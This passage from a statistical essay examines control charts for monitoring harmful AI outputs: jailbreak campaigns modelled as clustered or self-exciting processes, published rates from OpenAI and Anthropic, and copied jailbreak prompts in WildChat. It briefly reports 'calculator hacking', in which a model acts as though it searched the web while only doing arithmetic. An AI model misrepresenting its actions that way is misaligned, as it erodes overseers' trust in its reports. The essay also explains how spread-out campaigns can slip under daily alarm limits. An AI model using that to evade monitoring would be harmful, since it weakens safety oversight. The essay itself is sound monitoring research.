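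Small departures from a D of 1 are hard to interpret over a 25-day baseline, because a true Poisson process would show a D of 1.5 or more in about one such baseline in 20. Estimating the extra parameter also takes far more data than estimating the average. The study of geometric-Poisson charts found that its chart needed over 1,000 baseline samples to achieve the intended false-alarm rate, compared with the 25 to 30 usually recommended. That figure was for counts of a few defects per sample, so it may not apply here, but 1,000 days would be longer than most models stay in service.

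### A rate that drifts from day to day

Daily counts can be overdispersed without a campaign. If the underlying rate shifts slightly from day to day, for example because the news affects what people ask about, the counts will vary more than a Poisson model predicts, even when the reports within each day are independent.

Suppose that the expected count is $\mu$ on average, and that each day multiplies it by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a variance of $1/k$. The day's count then has two sources of variance, the Poisson variation around that day's rate and the movement of the rate itself:

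$$\text{variance} = \mu + \frac{\mu^2}{k}, \qquad D = 1 + \frac{\mu}{k}$$

If the random factor follows a gamma distribution, the counts follow a negative binomial distribution. A large $k$ means a steady rate. When $k$ is 400, the rate typically varies by only 5% from day to day.

| Queries a day | Expected reports | D when the rate varies by 5% | Days with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 200 | 1.5 | 1.4% |
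| 80 million | 320 | 1.8 | 2.5% |
| 120 million | 480 | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| 800 million | 3,200 | 9 | 32% |

More traffic makes the problem worse because it narrows the control limits. At 800 million queries a day, the limits are only 5.3% either side of the average, so an ordinary fluctuation of 5% nearly reaches them. If a company's traffic grew tenfold, its chart would fail even with no change in how its model and users behaved.

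In *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, Laney describes charts whose limits "hug" the mean while the points are scattered widely, most often when the samples are very large. Laney says that engineers at Western Electric, the American telephone manufacturer, already understood the cause in the 1950s. Minitab, a maker of statistical software, compares the problem to a significance test on a million observations, which can distinguish an average of 50.001 from one of 50 though the difference may have no practical importance. *A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart* (2023) also names very large samples and a changing event probability as the common conditions for overdispersion, and a popular AI model would have both.

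The way D changes with traffic helps identify its cause. If the number of small campaigns grows in proportion to traffic and their size stays the same, D stays constant. If the rate drifts, D grows with the expected count. D can also fall. If the service with the 400-report campaigns tripled its traffic without attracting more campaigns, its D would drop from 24 to about 9, because independent reports would make up more of the total.

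Ver Hoef and Boveng (2007), in *Quasi-Poisson vs. Negative Binomial Regression*, suggest checking this by grouping observations by their expected count, averaging the squared deviations in each group, and plotting those averages against the expected counts. A straight line through zero indicates a constant D, while a line that curves upwards indicates a drifting rate. They tried this on aerial counts of harbour seals in Alaska, where the constant-D model gave a D of about 26. The drifting-rate model fitted slightly better at sites with few seals, but the constant-D model fitted much better at sites with many.

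The example service could group its days by traffic in the same way. It would need well over a hundred quiet days, and as many busy ones, to distinguish a D of 1.5 on quiet days from 2.2 on busy days. If traffic hardly varies, the method doesn't work, because the two models then imply the same variance.

The overall pattern of daily counts can't show whether organised misuse caused the extra variation either. Statisticians distinguish true contagion, in which one event makes another more likely, from apparent contagion, in which events only seem linked because the underlying rate varies. Long notes in *Derivation of the negative binomial distribution from the compound Poisson process* that both can produce the same distribution. A company that finds a D of 2 should therefore check whether the reports share wording, accounts or timing before it blames organised misuse.

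### Reports that lead to more reports

The compound Poisson model treats the size of a campaign as given. A Hawkes process instead describes how a campaign grows. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks, and it could also describe a jailbreak that spreads as people see it work and copy it. The expected rate of reports at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0 + \sum_{t_i < t} g(t - t_i)$$

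Here $\lambda_0$ is the rate of reports that arise independently and the $t_i$ are the times of all earlier reports. Each earlier report raises the current rate by an amount $g$, which usually fades with time.

The effect of one report, added up over all later times, is the branching ratio, $\eta$. According to *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020), this is both the average number of events that one event directly triggers and the share of all events that earlier events triggered. If $\eta$ is 0.5, each independent report directly triggers half a report on average, which triggers another quarter, and so on, for a total of two reports including the original. In general, the average cluster size is $1/(1-\eta)$.

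*Hawkes Processes* (2015) gives the mean and variance of the count over a long period, $\lambda_0 t/(1-\eta)$ and $\lambda_0 t/(1-\eta)^3$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$D = \frac{1}{(1-\eta)^2}$$

| Branching ratio | Average cluster size | Long-run D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.67 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 |

An average cluster size of 5 thus gives a D of 25, compared with 9 for geometric clusters. Copying makes cluster sizes more uneven, because most jailbreaks attract no imitators while a few set off long chains. When $\eta$ is high, small changes in it also have a large effect on D. If people became slightly more likely to share prompts and $\eta$ rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the average number of reports would double but D would quadruple.

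If $\eta$ exceeds 1, each report leads to more than one further report on average, and the count can grow explosively. The count then has no stable average, so control limits have no meaning. Growth would stop when the company blocked the jailbreak or when interested users ran out.

These values of D apply only when each point on the chart covers much more time than the delay between one report and the next. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (Hardiman and Bouchaud, 2014) shows that shorter periods understate the variation because they split clusters. The table below gives D for a branching ratio of two-thirds, assuming the effect of each report fades exponentially.

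| Average delay before a triggered report | Daily chart | Weekly chart | 30-day chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 8.0 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| One day | 2.2 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| One week | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.7 |

If the average delay is one day, the false-alarm formula gives about 4% for a daily chart but 22% for a weekly one. An analyst who found a D of 2.2 in daily data and used it to set weekly limits would make those limits much too narrow.

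A change in the speed of copying can also look like a change in its strength. Hardiman and Bouchaud discuss earlier estimates for a stock-market futures contract, in which the branching ratio appeared to rise from about 0.25 in 1998 to 0.65 in 2010. Some researchers took this as a sign that the market was increasingly reacting to itself. But trading had also become much faster, and the rise disappeared when Hardiman and Bouchaud halved the measurement period every 18 months to keep pace. Similarly, if users began passing on jailbreaks within hours instead of days, a company's daily D would rise even if each jailbreak attracted no more imitators than before.

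The Hawkes model fits this setting imperfectly. It assumes that each report raises the rate of later reports by the same amount. But nobody outside the company sees the reports; people copy a prompt after seeing its output or a post about it, whether or not the output entered the log. A post by someone with a million followers also presumably leads to more copying than one by someone with ten. Reviewers can create clusters too. If a confirmed case prompts them to search the logs for similar wording, one report will lead to others even if no user copied anyone.

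### Cluster sizes with no stable variance

All the formulas for D require the average squared cluster size to be finite. Bohm and Zech require the same condition for their result that large compound Poisson totals follow a normal curve. Some distributions don't meet it. Suppose the chance that a campaign exceeds $x$ reports is proportional to $x^{-1.5}$, so that campaigns ten times as large are about 32 times as rare. The average size is finite, but the average squared size is infinite because the rare, very large campaigns contribute more to it than all the smaller ones together.

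The analyst can always calculate D from the data, but the estimate depends on how much data there is. With ten times as many campaigns in the baseline, the largest would typically be four to five times as big, and the estimated D would roughly double. The limits would keep widening as the baseline grew, so each shorter baseline would look unusually calm in hindsight.

A campaign can't be infinitely large, since the number of users is finite and companies limit how fast each account can send queries. A maximum size makes the variance finite. But with the same exponent and sizes from one report up to a maximum of $M$, D is roughly $\sqrt{M}$, which is 100 for a maximum of 10,000 reports and 1,000 for a maximum of a million. The company would have to know the size of the largest possible campaign to set its limits, and it has probably never seen a campaign that large. It would also need to measure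 real campaigns to find out whether they have such a heavy tail.

Hardiman and Bouchaud describe a similar problem in Hawkes processes. When the branching ratio is at its critical value of 1 and the influence of past events fades slowly enough, D grows indefinitely with the length of the period. In the example they simulate, it grows roughly as the period to the power 0.7, so going from daily to 30-day points would multiply D by about 11. (Their simulation used a ratio of 0.99, for which the growth eventually levels off.)

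### Campaigns that last for days

A campaign can last more than a day. Suppose the 400-report campaigns at the example service last ten days and produce 40 reports on each. The daily average is still 340, but the daily D falls from 24 to 3.3. Over longer periods the reports add up as before, and a weekly chart has a D of about 14, so the lower daily D doesn't mean the problem has become less serious.

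Counts on neighbouring days now have a correlation of about 0.64, because those days usually contain the same campaigns. A u-chart tests each day separately and doesn't account for this correlation. *Stein EWMA Control Charts for Count Processes* (2024) calls charts of this type "memory-less", since each plotted value contains no information about earlier counts beyond what the correlation carries over.

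Clustered reports make alarms come in groups. Three alarms in a week would be very unlikely if the days were independent, but a single long campaign, or two that overlap, could easily cause them. The average time between false alarms is therefore a poor predictor of how often staff will be busy. They might have two quiet months and then an alarm nearly every day for a week.

The chart can also miss a long campaign. An extra 400 reports would certainly trigger an alarm if they all arrived on one day, but they may not if they are spread evenly over ten days. If the baseline contains no campaigns, 40 extra reports a day give a 22% chance of an alarm each day and a 92% chance of at least one over the ten days. If the baseline contains the usual share of campaigns, the limit is higher, so the daily chance falls to 2.5% and more than three-quarters of such campaigns trigger no alarm unless they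 overlap with others.

Quality Digest's *Poisoned by Assumption* uses a fictional technician who charts paint defects on boat engines to illustrate the general problem. The counts rise and fall in an obvious cycle, so the samples depend on one another, yet no point is outside the limits. A manager who looked only for alarms would think the process was fine.

Dependence between days also distorts charts that estimate normal variation from the differences between neighbouring days, because it makes the estimate too low. At the example service, those differences would give a D of only 1.2, because a campaign that raises the rate on both days cancels out. Minitab's guidance mentions the same effect in manufacturing, where gradual tool wear can make successive samples more alike than they would be by chance.

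On a CUSUM chart, which adds up deviations over several days, a long campaign looks the same as a lasting rise in the model's failure rate. The chart would probably signal within a few days. This is useful if a company wants to detect campaigns, but a nuisance if it is looking for faults in a new release.

### Changes in the model and changes in its users

An alarm on a campaign day is not obviously false. *Stein EWMA Control Charts for Count Processes* uses the standard definition, in which an alarm is true if the process has changed and false otherwise. On a day with 400 extra reports, the rate of reported harmful outputs has more than doubled, from 4 to 9 per million. People received those outputs, and the company will want to know about them.

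One could argue that campaigns are part of the normal process. If a 400-report campaign has arrived every 20 days on average for years, another one is to be expected. On this view, all 18 of the yearly campaign alarms are false.

The first view is more useful for deciding what to do. A large campaign is an assignable cause in Shewhart's sense, so staff have something to look for. Alarms at the lower limit on quiet days, and alarms that occur when dozens of small clusters happen to coincide, are false by any practical definition because there is no such cause to find.

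But even a true alarm doesn't show whether the model or its users changed. The number of reports depends on how many people attempt to get harmful outputs, how often they succeed and how often the company detects those outputs. Suppose the service normally receives 10,000 recognisable jailbreak attempts a day and 1% of them succeed, giving 100 of its 320 reports. A faulty update that raises the success rate to 5% would add 400 reports. So would 500 people each trying a new jailbreak that works 80% of the time. Either way, the day's total is about 720 reports, and the point on the chart is at the same height.

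The right response depends on the cause. Restoring the previous version of the model would fix the faulty update, but it would not stop the new jailbreak if the older version is equally vulnerable. Counting attempts, including those the model refused, could help distinguish the two cases, because after the faulty update attempts would stay near 10,000 but more of them would succeed. This works only if the company recognises the attempts, and people often design new jailbreaks to look like harmless requests.

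The two explanations can also both be true. A jailbreak relies on a weakness that was probably there before anyone found it. A model release might have introduced the weakness three weeks before users changed their behaviour and set off the alarm. The alarm shows when people began to exploit the weakness, not when the company introduced it.

Frequent campaign alarms can mislead staff even when each one is justified. Staff who trace 18 alarms a year to jailbreak campaigns may assume that the next one has the same cause, when it might be a faulty filter. A campaign can also hide a simultaneous fault. If the background rate rises by 20% on a campaign day, the total goes from about 720 to 784, and the chart raises the same alarm either way.

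## Published rates of harmful outputs and what they divide by

The example service's rate of 4 reports per million queries is invented. Real rates to compare it with are scarce, because companies mostly release counts without usage figures. OpenAI has come closest to publishing a comparable rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often ChatGPT showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior per 100,000 assistant turns. An assistant turn is one answer from the model, so the unit is close to a query.

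### OpenAI's rates per 100,000 answers

To forecast a new model's rates before its release, the researchers took a uniform random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and kept each conversation up to the sampled message. The new model then wrote the next answer. GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, graded each answer, with a separate prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. After the release, the same graders read a sample of the new model's real answers, so the forecast and the outcome were measured the same way.

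The samples cover about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 in two weeks. They leave out Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from business accounts, the coding tool Codex and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. They also leave out users who haven't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People planning misuse may well prefer some of those routes, so the rates across all traffic could be higher.

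OpenAI also had an older test covering nine categories of forbidden content. It used real prompts that had led its models to misbehave. The researchers converted each test score into an estimated rate using the scores and measured rates of three earlier models. All figures below are per 100,000 answers.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast by simulation | GPT-5.4, estimated from the older test | GPT-5.4, measured |
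|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
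| Sum | 225.5 | 207.8 | 167.8 | 274.2 |

The sum for GPT-5.4 is about 2,700 per million answers, nearly 700 times the example service's rate. An answer that falls into two categories is counted twice. Most of the gap probably comes from how harmful outputs are found. OpenAI's graders read every answer in the sample, so they catch outputs that a company's log would miss because nobody noticed them or because they were too mild to complain about.

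OpenAI had validated the graders, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect, and even a small error rate matters when violations are this rare. If the self-harm grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 50,000, its mistakes would account for about 2 per 100,000, more than half of the measured rate of 3.7.

### How well the forecasts did

Over three releases, 13 of the category rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes correctly, and the older test predicted seven. When small changes were included, the simulation got 20 of 27 directions right and the older test got 16. For GPT-5.4 alone, each method got seven of nine right.

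The simulation estimated the GPT-5.4 rate better than the older test did in six of the nine categories. The older test did especially badly on non-violent wrongdoing, because GPT-5.4 failed none of that test's prompts and the estimate fell almost to zero. The overall difference had a p-value of 0.047, but the researchers got this figure after seeing the outcomes and correcting a mistake that had made the older test look worse than it was, so they don't treat the result as confirmation.

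The simulation did less well against a simpler method, which assumed that the new model would behave like the last one. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much.

OpenAI's figures suggest that a new model needs a baseline from its own traffic, and that such a forecast wouldn't work as a provisional baseline from the day of release. Suppose a company graded 100,000 answers a day and set its limits from the forecast sum of 208 cases. The upper limit would be 251. At the measured rate of 274, the chart would raise an alarm on about nine days in ten, even though the rate hadn't changed since the release. With limits based on GPT-5.2's rate, it would still raise an alarm on about six days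 in ten.

The largest error was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment in the simulated setting. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product, rather than from changes in what people asked. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

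The rates also changed while a single model was in service. In the typical category, they varied more between weeks within one deployment than from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. Changes to OpenAI's instructions to the model explain some of this variation, and sampling error presumably explains some of it in the rarer categories. Even so, ChatGPT seems unlikely to have the steady rate between releases that the u-chart requires.

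### The binomial assumption and random sampling

Williams and colleagues score their forecasts with a binomial likelihood. If the graders flag $K$ of $N$ answers and the forecast rate is $p$, the score is

$$-\left[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

A lower score means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The formula treats each answer as a separate trial with the same chance of a violation. At such low rates, the binomial distribution is almost identical to the Poisson. For a rate of 274 per 100,000, its variance is only 0.3% smaller. Both distributions assume that violations occur independently, and organised misuse breaks that assumption.

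Random sampling largely rescues the assumption, because it breaks up clusters. Suppose that graders read a random fraction $q$ of all answers. Two reports from the same campaign will both be in the sample only rarely, and the dispersion index of the sampled count becomes

$$D_{\text{sample}} = 1 + q(D - 1)$$

OpenAI's 700,000 conversations over two weeks average 50,000 a day. If the example service sampled 50,000 of its 80 million daily queries, a D of 24 would fall to 1.01, and Poisson limits would be nearly exact.

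However, sampling also removes most of the events. If harmful outputs were as rare as the example service's reports, daily samples of 50,000 would contain about one every five days, and a campaign of 400 would add an average of a quarter of a case. Graded samples therefore suit behaviours that occur tens of times per 100,000 answers, but not rare harms, and they can't detect campaigns.

The researchers assumed that their audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times among 700,000 answers. They calculated that a behaviour would almost certainly appear that often if its true rate were 0.00286% or more. At the example service, a behaviour just below that rate could still occur about 2,300 times a day.

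Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample its traffic. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had each new model answer prompts from 100,000 of these conversations. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own data. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but the error is much larger than the distance from the average to the control limits at the example service, which is only 17%.

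### Anthropic's flag rate and test results

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how often Anthropic's classifiers flag exchanges, rather than how often a model produces harmful outputs. The classifiers block answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic ran the new system on live traffic with blocking turned off, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 per million. In the paper, a lower rate is better because the system refuses everything it flags when blocking is on, including harmless requests.

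The previous version had a rate of 0.38%, or 3,800 per million. The rate then fell by 87%, with no sign that users had become less dangerous. The traffic may have differed between the two measurements, but the comparison gives an idea of how much changing the detector can move a chart of raw flags.

Flags are so common that a busy service would have very narrow Poisson limits. With 100 million exchanges a day, it would expect 50,000 flags, with a standard deviation of 224. The three-sigma limits would be 500 ± 6.7 per million, or about 1.3% either side of the average. If the underlying rate varied from day to day with a standard deviation of 1%, about 22% of days would fall outside the limits. With a standard deviation of 5%, about 79% would.

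The same paper also gives rates with the opposite problem. Anthropic invited people to look for serious flaws in successive versions of its defences. A serious flaw was a way around the defences that worked on most of a set of dangerous test questions. The intervals below assume that the discoveries follow a Poisson distribution.

| System | Flaws found | Test queries | Flaws per million queries | 95% interval |
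|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Single new classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The last interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, the unit that Cunningham and colleagues use. The final version has the lowest rate, but one flaw is too few to show that it is better than the two-stage version. If the two were equally secure, testers would still have about a 52% chance of finding no more than one of the six flaws in the final version. Even the difference between 13 flaws and five has about an 11% probability of arising by chance.

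The true uncertainty is probably even wider. A tester who gets close to a flaw will keep working on it, so the queries are far from independent. The company also changed the rewards and the questions between some of the rounds. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because nearly every query in the denominator came from someone trying to break the system.

### OpenAI's child-safety reports

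OpenAI's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children form a longer series but have no denominator. OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada gave the earliest of these figures in a letter to two senators (Park, 2024).

| Period | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January to June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
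| January to June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Reports increased 79-fold in the first year. Growth in use explains little of this. According to WIRED's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), the head of ChatGPT announced in August 2025 that the app had four times as many weekly users as a year earlier. If reports per user had stayed the same, OpenAI would have sent about 3,800 reports in the first half of 2025, or 5% of the actual number.

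The number of pieces of content increased only 23-fold. Reports increased more because the average report covered 3.4 pieces of content in 2024 and one a year later (last column). If OpenAI had kept grouping content as it did in 2024, the 74,559 pieces would have produced about 21,700 reports. Per user, reports increased about 20-fold but content increased less than sixfold. Neither is obviously the right measure, since both of OpenAI's totals can include the same image more than once.

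OpenAI's detection methods also changed. Park's letter of December 2024 describes software that checked attempted uploads to OpenAI's image tools for abuse material, and a filter that compared uploads with known images. By September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company was also using its own models to find possible abuse and reporting requests for such material as well as uploads. OpenAI told WIRED that it had invested in reviewing more cases towards the end of 2024 and had added more places where users could upload images. Its video generator, Sora, also became widely available in December 2024.

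Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the remaining sixfold or 20-fold increase came from each of these changes, or how much came from users. A u-chart with weekly users as the exposure would have correctly raised an alarm, because something had changed, but it couldn't have shown whether children were in more danger.

A new law can also change such counts. A 2024 American law requires online platforms to report more kinds of child exploitation. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, reports of child sex trafficking from all platforms rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, an increase NCMEC attributes directly to the law.

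The 69% rise in OpenAI's reports over the following year is easier to interpret, because the number of pieces of content it reported grew by the same proportion. The way OpenAI groups content into reports therefore explains none of the rise. If the number of users grew by more than 69%, the number of reports per user fell.

### Queries, conversations or users

A company with its own usage data still has to choose a denominator. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes three options for AI in hospitals. The number of harmed patients could be divided by every output of the AI system, every decision in which a clinician responded to a recommendation, or every patient visit in which the system was active. A single hospital stay can involve hundreds of outputs that nobody reads, so the rate per output would be far lower than the rate per visit. Santoro argues that each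 choice implies a different view of who is responsible for the harm.

For a chatbot, the main candidates for the denominator are queries (or answers), conversations (or sessions) and users. The choice can affect whether the rate of harmful outputs appears to be improving. Suppose the example service has 10 million daily users in both spring and autumn, but they use it more in autumn.

| | Spring | Autumn | Change |
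|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a day | 320 | 400 | +25% |
| Per million queries | 4.0 (80 million queries) | 3.3 (120 million) | −17% |
| Per million conversations | 16 (20 million conversations) | 16 (25 million) | None |
| Per million users | 32 (10 million users) | 40 (10 million) | +25% |

All three rates are correct. An answer is now less likely to be harmful, but a user is more likely to receive a harmful one on a given day. The first rate suits an engineer checking whether the model has changed, and the last suits a regulator concerned with the public's exposure.

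The denominator of a u-chart should be a quantity that the number of reports is proportional to when nothing else changes. Queries are the natural choice because the model can fail on each one. But a product change that adds many queries with almost no risk can lower the rate without improving safety. If the example service began answering 80 million simple web searches a day with the same model, its rate could halve. If long conversations are riskier than short ones, the query count also doesn't reflect the difference. Charting the rate per user alongside the rate per query would at least show when the two diverge.

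Another option is to divide by the number of occasions on which a particular harm could happen. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, require the analyst to state who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. Their main example concerns conversations in which American users seek support about suicide or self-harm. They estimate that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024, and that the AI system encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of them. For 2025, their estimates are about 12 million and 4 million. Harmful conversations rose by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the rate fell from 60% to 33%.

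These estimates are less independent than they look, because Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the share of poor responses that OpenAI had published for its models. That share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in the next two months and 8% for the rest of the year, so the falling rate is an input to the calculation rather than a finding. OpenAI had measured the shares on deliberately difficult conversations, so they probably overstate the rate in ordinary ones. The researchers also apply the shares to other companies' chatbots. Allowing for rough uncertainty in all four estimates, they calculate a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per exposure fell.

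GPT-5.4's measured rate for self-harm was 37 per million answers of every kind, while the estimate for 2025 is about 333,000 per million conversations about self-harm. The second rate is about 9,000 times the first, mainly because it divides only by conversations about self-harm, which are a very small share of all conversations. If that share changed, the first rate would change but the second would not. The models and the definitions of harm also differ.

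### Adding usage to public incident databases

People without access to company logs often start from public databases of AI incidents, which editors and software compile mostly from news stories. To turn counts from these databases into rates, they have to estimate how much people use the systems and what share of incidents reach the news.

Self-driving cars allow a test of the second part, because companies testing them in California must report every collision to the state within ten days. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with the AI Incident Database over 85 months, although their stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The database had up to four incidents a month and the state had up to 22 collisions, with a correlation of 0.12 between the two. Because news coverage lags behind events,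 the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months, but the correlation never exceeded 0.20.

They then sorted the months in each series into phases, such as rapid expansion or a stable high level. The two series agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. News-based counts were therefore nearly useless for telling when collisions became more or less common, even for a technology that gets heavy coverage.

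The counts are also too small to chart. Over a longer period, the database had 75 self-driving incidents in 128 months, or about 0.6 a month. A control chart would raise an alarm at three incidents in a month, and even if the true rate doubled, the chart would raise one in only about one month in nine.

California also publishes the number of miles driven without a human in control, so Abraham and colleagues could calculate incidents per million miles. That rate declined from late 2020 to late 2024, while the number of incidents was flat. They attribute the number of incidents to growing use rather than growing danger. But the decline in the rate had a p-value of 0.27, so the data are also consistent with no change.

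No one records how much deepfake tools are used. As a stand-in, the same researchers used the number of people who had bookmarked eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They also allowed for overdispersion with a negative binomial model, in which a month with three expected incidents has a D of 5.5. But bookmarks are a poor measure of how many fake videos exist, and a better model of the variance can't correct for that.

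Rates can be hard to compare even when the denominator is accurate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the crash reports that American companies must send to the federal road-safety agency. Several reports can describe the same crash, some details are unverified, and some companies learn about crashes more reliably than others. Dividing by miles doesn't fix these problems or adjust for the kinds of road or weather in which each company drives. Two chatbot companies with the same rate per million queries could differ in similar ways, for example if one serves mostly programmers and the other mostly teenagers. Lin and colleagues accept that such data are useful for monitoring a system but object to ranking companies by them.

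*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on insurance, makes the broadest attempt to compare incidents with use. It builds one index of incidents and another of usage, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages news-reported incidents, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose, including banned accounts and child-safety reports. The usage index averages the numbers of users and messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending. By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 and the usage index to 19, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen by about 80%.

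The ratio still fell clearly in 44 of 45 versions when the researchers removed one or two of the data sources at a time. In the other version, which counted incidents only from the companies' own disclosures, it rose sharply. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to missing data for 2023, which is plausible. But the fall still depends on news stories and lawsuits, and the researchers suspect that news outlets increasingly ignore routine AI failures. If so, part of the fall reflects journalists' fading interest. Models that write long chains of reasoning and Google's use of AI in ordinary searches also inflate the amount of text, the measure of usage.

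One administrative decision could also have changed the result. OpenAI's moderation figures for 2024 include a bulk removal of links to conversations users had shared, which made up more than 80% of the actions the company listed as taken on its own initiative that year. The researchers sensibly excluded these removals because they had one cause and did not reflect how often the models failed.

Only one of their comparisons uses incidents and usage from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. This ratio is the closest published comparison to a u-chart's rate, and it shows a much smaller improvement than the combined index. However, it has only two annual points, and a modest improvement in detection during 2025 could have hidden a larger fall in the rate of harm.

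## Clustering in chat logs and reported campaigns

D depends on whether the harmful outputs came from unconnected people or from a few who kept trying. OpenAI's published rates don't show this because they are averages over hundreds of thousands of conversations. No AI company appears to have published the sizes of jailbreak campaigns against its models, so the available evidence is public chat logs from 2023 and 2024 and reports about unusually large events.

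### Seven copied prompts in WildChat

Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats, as a substitute for OpenAI's own traffic. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WILDCHAT*, 2024) built it by offering free, anonymous access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to the release of their chats. From April 2023 to the end of April 2024, they collected about a million conversations containing 2.6 million exchanges.

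Many of the jailbreak prompts in these conversations were exact copies of text circulating online. The researchers counted the uses and users of the seven most prominent ones. They treated an attempt as successful if either of two classifiers flagged the model's answer. The letters below replace the prompts' names.

| Prompt | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
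| B | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| C | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| D | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| E | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| F | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| G | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |
| Total | 9,845 | 1,297 | 7.6 | 52% |

The total of 1,297 counts anyone who tried two of the prompts twice.

These figures give a minimum for D if each user's attempts all fall in one charting period. Treat each user as a separate campaign, and suppose that everyone who used a given prompt used it equally often. If prompt $j$ has $U_j$ uses and $N_j$ users, each campaign has $U_j/N_j$ attempts, and the ratio of the average squared size to the average size is

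$$D = \frac{\sum_j U_j^2/N_j}{\sum_j U_j} = \frac{107{,}389}{9{,}845} \approx 10.9$$

D would be higher than 10.9 if some users of a prompt made more attempts than others. If attempts per user followed a geometric distribution for each prompt, D would be 20.8. Even at 10.9, a u-chart of these attempts would give a false alarm on about 36% of days. The estimate relies heavily on prompt A, whose 211 users contribute two-thirds of the numerator.

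The timing assumption is strong, because the collection period lasted 388 days and the published counts don't show how each user's attempts were spread over it. If each user scattered them at random over $k$ days, the daily D would be $1 + (D-1)/k$, which is 2.4 for a week and 1.03 for the whole period. People trying to get past a refusal probably make several attempts in one sitting, which would put the true figure nearer the top of the range. A researcher could check the timing using WildChat's timestamps and scrambled network addresses.

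The user counts are also approximate. Zhao and colleagues estimated them from IP addresses, and some users' addresses changed mid-conversation. One person may therefore be counted as several, which makes the clusters look too small. The clusters look too large when several people share an address.

Users who copy the same prompt may also belong to one larger campaign. Treating each of the seven prompts as one campaign would give a D of about 2,500 if all uses of each prompt fell in one period, but on a daily chart they would clearly span more than one day.

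### From attempts to harmful outputs

The D of 10.9 applies to attempts, and failed attempts produce no report. If each attempt succeeds independently at the rate for its prompt, the seven prompts yield about 5,100 harmful outputs with a D of 7.9. D is lower for outputs because failed attempts leave fewer of them in each user's cluster.

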